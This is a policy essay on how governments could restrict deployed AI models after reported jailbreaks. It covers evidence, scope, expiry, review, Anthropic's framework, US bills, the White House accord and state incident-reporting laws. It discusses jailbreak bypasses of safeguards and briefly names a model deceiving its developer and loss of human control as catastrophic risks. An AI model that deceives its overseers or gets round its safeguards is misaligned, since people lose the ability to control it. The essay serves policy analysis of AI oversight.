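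A security official would probably find the second row too weak for a model like Mythos. British testers extended one Fable jailbreak within days, and attackers might do the same while most of the model stayed available. The official would allow full withdrawal after any reproduced bypass of a top model, and would make the provider prove its repair before the model returned. Full withdrawal is reasonable if testers have already shown that the model can do something catastrophic without its safeguards, because they then only need to learn how much the bypass unlocks. Requiring the provider to prove its repair would keep a model offline whenever the tests were inconclusive.

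A provider would object to the first row because a competitor's untested claim could shut down part of its product for two days. It would also want a judge to approve anything longer, and the government to pay for false alarms. Compensation would make officials more careful, but it might also make them hesitate to issue a justified order against a company with very large revenues. A judge's approval seems more useful for renewals, which easily become routine. BIS, for example, renewed its order against Mahan Air for more than 15 years. One solution is to let the agency renew a restriction on a model once and require a court to approve any further extension.

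### The finding and the evidence behind it

An order should begin with a finding that someone could prove wrong. For example, officials might write that CAISI's testers sent the public version of a model 50 requests using the reported technique, that the model wrote working attack code in 14 cases, and that four other public models never did. The provider could then reply that the testers had used the wrong version, or that a fifth model wrote working attack code just as often, but it couldn't usefully reply to the phrase "unacceptable risk". Officials should also include what they don't yet know, such as whether anyone besides the reporter has the technique.

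The June order had a weak basis by this measure. *Echoes of Export Control Past*, from the defence analysis firm Forecast International, quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim's objection that the order rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger. Ten days before the order, the president had given officials 60 days to develop such a threshold for hacking abilities, and they had almost certainly not finished when he issued it.

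The provider needs the exact prompts and settings, and the answers they produced. Officials can usually share these without naming whoever reported the misuse. They may have to keep other evidence secret, such as an intercepted message showing that a foreign army plans to use the model. In that case, a representative with security clearance can examine that evidence on the provider's behalf.

Britain uses lawyers called special advocates for this purpose in some national security cases. A special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party, but generally can't discuss it with that party afterwards. The advocate may therefore miss an innocent explanation that the party could have supplied. A dispute about a jailbreak also needs an engineer with a security clearance, because a lawyer may not notice that a test script would fail on a real target. Providers could arrange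 clearances for a few engineers before an emergency arises.

Customers need some information too. Diana Shutzer and Nicholas Solosky, who lead the government contracts team at the law firm Spencer Fane, point out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the government imposed and lifted the June controls without notifying the businesses that relied on the models. An order could include a short public summary that names the affected service and the expiry date but leaves out the technique.

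### A scope that the provider can carry out

A partial ban becomes a total one when the provider can't tell the banned users from the rest. The June order depended on nationality, which AI companies don't ask about when someone opens an account. The R Street Institute adds that users can disguise their location with a virtual private network, and that an American could forward the model's answers to a foreigner. A location check would also have failed to identify foreign engineers working in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

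Even a good check can leave the provider open to penalties. Suppose a service has a million users, 10,000 of them in the banned group, and the provider classifies people correctly 99% of the time. It would still let in 100 banned users and shut out 9,900 lawful ones. If the order forbids access by any banned user and threatens criminal penalties, the company's lawyers will probably advise switching the model off for everyone. An order can avoid this by requiring reasonable checks and exempting honest mistakes from punishment.

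A short deadline has a similar effect. A provider with 90 minutes to comply can only use controls it has already built, and for many models the only suitable one may be shutting the model down. With two days, it might be able to limit the model to business customers whose identity it has verified. Officials should therefore ask what the provider can block now and what it could block by the next day. They can demand that the provider close known attackers' accounts within minutes, because this requires no new software and affects few lawful users.

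The provider should also be free to propose another measure that gives the same protection. It may know, for instance, that a classifier can block the dangerous requests without disabling a whole function. Independent testers and the provider's staff who are fixing the problem need to keep their access, whatever their nationality.

A US official later said that the government had wanted the total shutdown in June. If so, the order should have explicitly required one. A judge or legislator who reads a ban on foreign users will ask whether foreign users are the danger, and may never consider whether the evidence justified cutting off everyone else.

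### Expiry, lifting and review

An order with no end date stays in force until the provider persuades someone to lift it. Automatic expiry shifts that burden to the government, which has to produce better evidence or let the model return. It also ends old orders that officials might not get round to withdrawing after they have moved on to another crisis.

The order should name an independent tester and set a deadline for the results a few days before the restriction expires. Without that deadline, an agency could let the period run out and then ask for more time because testing wasn't finished. If the provider delays testing by refusing access, the agency should be able to extend the restriction for as long as the refusal lasts.

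Criteria for lifting an order have to be achievable. In June, officials reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer can currently provide. It might be better to require 300 consecutive failed attempts using the original technique and variations unknown to the provider, which would suggest a success rate below about 1%. For help with a biological weapon, officials might require several thousand consecutive failures.

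A restriction can also stop being worthwhile even if the developer has not fixed the model, for instance if a competitor publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. Officials should then lift the restriction unless they can show that it still prevents enough harm to justify the burden it imposes.

In their 18 June letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the four House members asked what criteria the department would apply to withdraw the licence requirement for Fable, revise it so that the public regained access, or grant Anthropic a licence. They also asked who would make each decision about access and how long it would take. A provider needs these answers in the order itself, because the fastest way to restore access may depend on the kind of evidence it can produce.

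In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls, but Spencer Fane notes that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic therefore got its models back without learning what would make it lose them again. A better letter would have listed the commitments whose breach could lead to new controls and given Anthropic a fixed time to correct any breach.

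Someone other than the official who signed the order should hear the provider's challenge, preferably before the first renewal. That reviewer should be able to rule even after the order has lapsed. Legion's lawsuit ended once Fable returned, and no court decided whether the order had been lawful. If the misuse report proves false, the agency should say so as publicly as it announced the restriction, since customers may otherwise keep avoiding a model that was never dangerous.

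### What governments and companies have proposed

Five US measures address parts of this problem, but none combines a power to restrict a deployed model quickly with firm rules on evidence and expiry.

| Measure | What officials could do about a deployed model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework | Restrict it in extreme cases, possibly only through a court | A company's proposal |
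| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing compulsory, as it concerns voluntary review of new models | In effect, with unpublished criteria |
| Great American AI Act | Seek a court injunction if the developer breaks its transparency duties | A draft that Congress has not passed |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Nothing compulsory, as companies hire their own auditors | Six companies have agreed to the first deadlines |
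| California and New York reporting laws | Receive reports of serious incidents and seek fines for failing to report | California's applies now, and New York's from January 2027 |

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential* two days before the order against his company. He compares advanced models to airliners and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests. A qualified third party would first assess the model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

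Anthropic's (2026) longer framework, published alongside the essay, lists the violations that would let an agency act. Three concern the process: missing reports, an unqualified or biased evaluator, or an evaluator who had too little time or access. The fourth is a finding by the developer or evaluator that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. Remedies range from fines to a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

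The framework then offers several ways to restrain the agency. One would require it to sue before imposing anything. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, it could impose a temporary remedy, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another would bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, whoever made them.

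Forecast International suggests that Amodei's essay could have hurt Anthropic in court, because the government had acted on one of his four dangers after an assessment by an outside company, Amazon. The comparison is weak because Anthropic's framework requires an evaluator to have no financial interest in the developer, and Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon had also reported only one jailbreak, which is much less than an assessment of the whole model.

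However, the framework is better suited to scheduled reviews than to sudden reports. If officials can't rely on their own assessment, a jailbreak reproduced by the NSA isn't enough to justify a restriction until the developer or an independent evaluator adopts the finding. The framework allows a government body to become an evaluator eventually, which would solve this problem. Until then, a country using the framework would need an evaluator on call.

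OpenAI's gentler proposal, published eight days earlier, doesn't let its outside evaluator block a release (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Anthropic expected to face suspicion for wanting more, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The obligations would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. Small competitors would be exempt, though a growing one would face new costs when it crossed either threshold.

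President Trump's order of 2 June, by contrast, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" and relies on developers to let officials examine new models for up to 30 days before release. The R Street Institute says an earlier plan allowed 90 days, which the president dropped after industry leaders warned of losing ground to China. In early August the leading companies agreed to a review framework, but the administration didn't publish its thresholds or the list of models it covers (Fortune, 2026). In another Fortune (2026) article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing a hacking test helps developers train models for it. But a company can't judge whether a restriction is consistent with the framework if it doesn't know how officials treated its competitors.

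Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Obernolte, a Republican, later joined the letter asking Lutnick for his evidence. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, large developers would have to report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatened imminent death or serious injury. Auditors licensed by CAISI would check developers' safety plans. Developers could face fines of up to $1 million a day, and federal or state attorneys general could ask a court to stop violations. The summary doesn't mention any agency power to suspend a model, so the act might not cover a dangerous jailbreak if the model's developer had followed every rule.

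Senators considered stronger powers in the autumn. One draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Negotiations over a bipartisan bill had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senators also blocked John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*), and a Republican objection stopped a safety bill from Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Both parties had produced proposals, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

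President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Amazon, whose report led to the Fable suspension, did not sign it.

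The companies agreed in December to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An auditor who already knows a company's systems could still save a day or more in an emergency, but the company will have chosen and paid that auditor. Anthropic suggests in its framework that agencies rate evaluators and, in important cases, assign them to developers at random. Using the same method for the accord's auditors would make their findings more convincing.

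California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too. New York's law will require a report within 72 hours. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, certain thefts of a model's weights, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the danger. It doesn't cover a jailbreak that hasn't yet hurt anyone, so Amazon's finding probably wouldn't have qualified.

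Anthropic's framework uses a similar definition and has the same gap. Lawmakers could close the gap by adding any reproduced jailbreak that gives a serious capability gain. If they added every jailbreak, the agency would receive so many reports that it might miss the important ones.

### Licensing by threat

Some critics of the June order fear how officials could use this power, even if they rarely did. The R Street Institute argues that the order amounted to mandatory preclearance, which the president had disclaimed ten days earlier, and that it involved less procedure than the voluntary review. It warns that any later administration could use the same power against a company it found inconvenient, without showing actual harm. On this view, a developer that knows its model could be pulled on a Friday evening will ask permission before each release, whether or not a law requires it. The developer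 that limited its new models to approved partners in late June, at the government's request, may be an early example.

In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) bases a similar objection on the legal principles that people should be able to learn the rules before they act, officials should stay within their clear authority, and similar cases should be treated alike. Frazier observes that the public heard about the order from Anthropic, that almost nobody had foreseen it, and that other developers also sold models with advanced hacking abilities.

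These are stronger arguments against an unwritten power than against a written one. Frazier himself wants Congress to pass a law. Anthropic similarly said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in statute. Leaving the law as it is wouldn't protect developers, because the Commerce Department can still send another letter.

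A new statute would help only if officials could no longer use an export letter instead. Otherwise they would follow the statute's careful procedure when they had good evidence and send an export letter when they didn't. Legislators could make the statute the only way to restrict public access to a hosted model over a misuse report, and leave export law to govern transfers of weights.

Informal pressure would remain a problem under any statute, because a company that gets a call from a senior official will think about the order that might follow. Congress could require officials to record each request to delay or limit a model and report it to a committee. This wouldn't stop the calls, but legislators could see whether one company received far more of them than its rivals. Limiting the power when the evidence is weak would also reduce the threat. If a bypass alone can justify only a week's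 block on one function, an official can't credibly threaten to remove the whole model over one.

### Fast attacks and fixed rules

The opposite objection is that fixed requirements for proof would leave a government unable to act when it most needed to. Criminals can spread through a network in under an hour, much faster than anyone can compare five models. Evidence about a biological weapon may take weeks to assess. An intelligence agency may have one good source and be unable to reveal even a summary without endangering that person. Attackers who knew the rules could keep their activity just below the threshold. The strict definition of imminent danger that Congress adopted in 2016 for painkiller suspensions carries the same risk of acting too late.

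Governments can partly solve this by requiring little proof for the first step and more for each later one. On the scale above, officials can preserve the evidence based on a report alone, and block a dangerous function for 48 hours if a credible reporter describes a severe danger. If an attack is already under way, they can have the attackers' accounts closed as soon as those accounts can be identified from the logs. They need the comparison with other models only when they want to extend the restriction. A slow biological assessment is harder to fit in, but two experts could give a provisional opinion within a week, and the law could allow one renewal on that basis.

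In the remaining case, one secret report is the only evidence of a severe danger that nothing short of full withdrawal would stop. A government will probably act then whatever the law says, so the law should provide for it. The law could let a cabinet member withdraw a model for 48 hours by signing a statement that no narrower measure would work, and require that person to show the secret evidence to a judge within a day. The government would need the judge's consent to withdraw the model again on the same evidence.

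Officials may use such an exception for ordinary cases because it is the quickest route. Requiring a named minister to sign each order gives that minister a reason for restraint, since he or she would be answerable if the report turned out to be a competitor's exaggeration. An annual count of how often ministers used the exception, and how often independent tests later confirmed the danger, would help legislators decide whether to narrow it.
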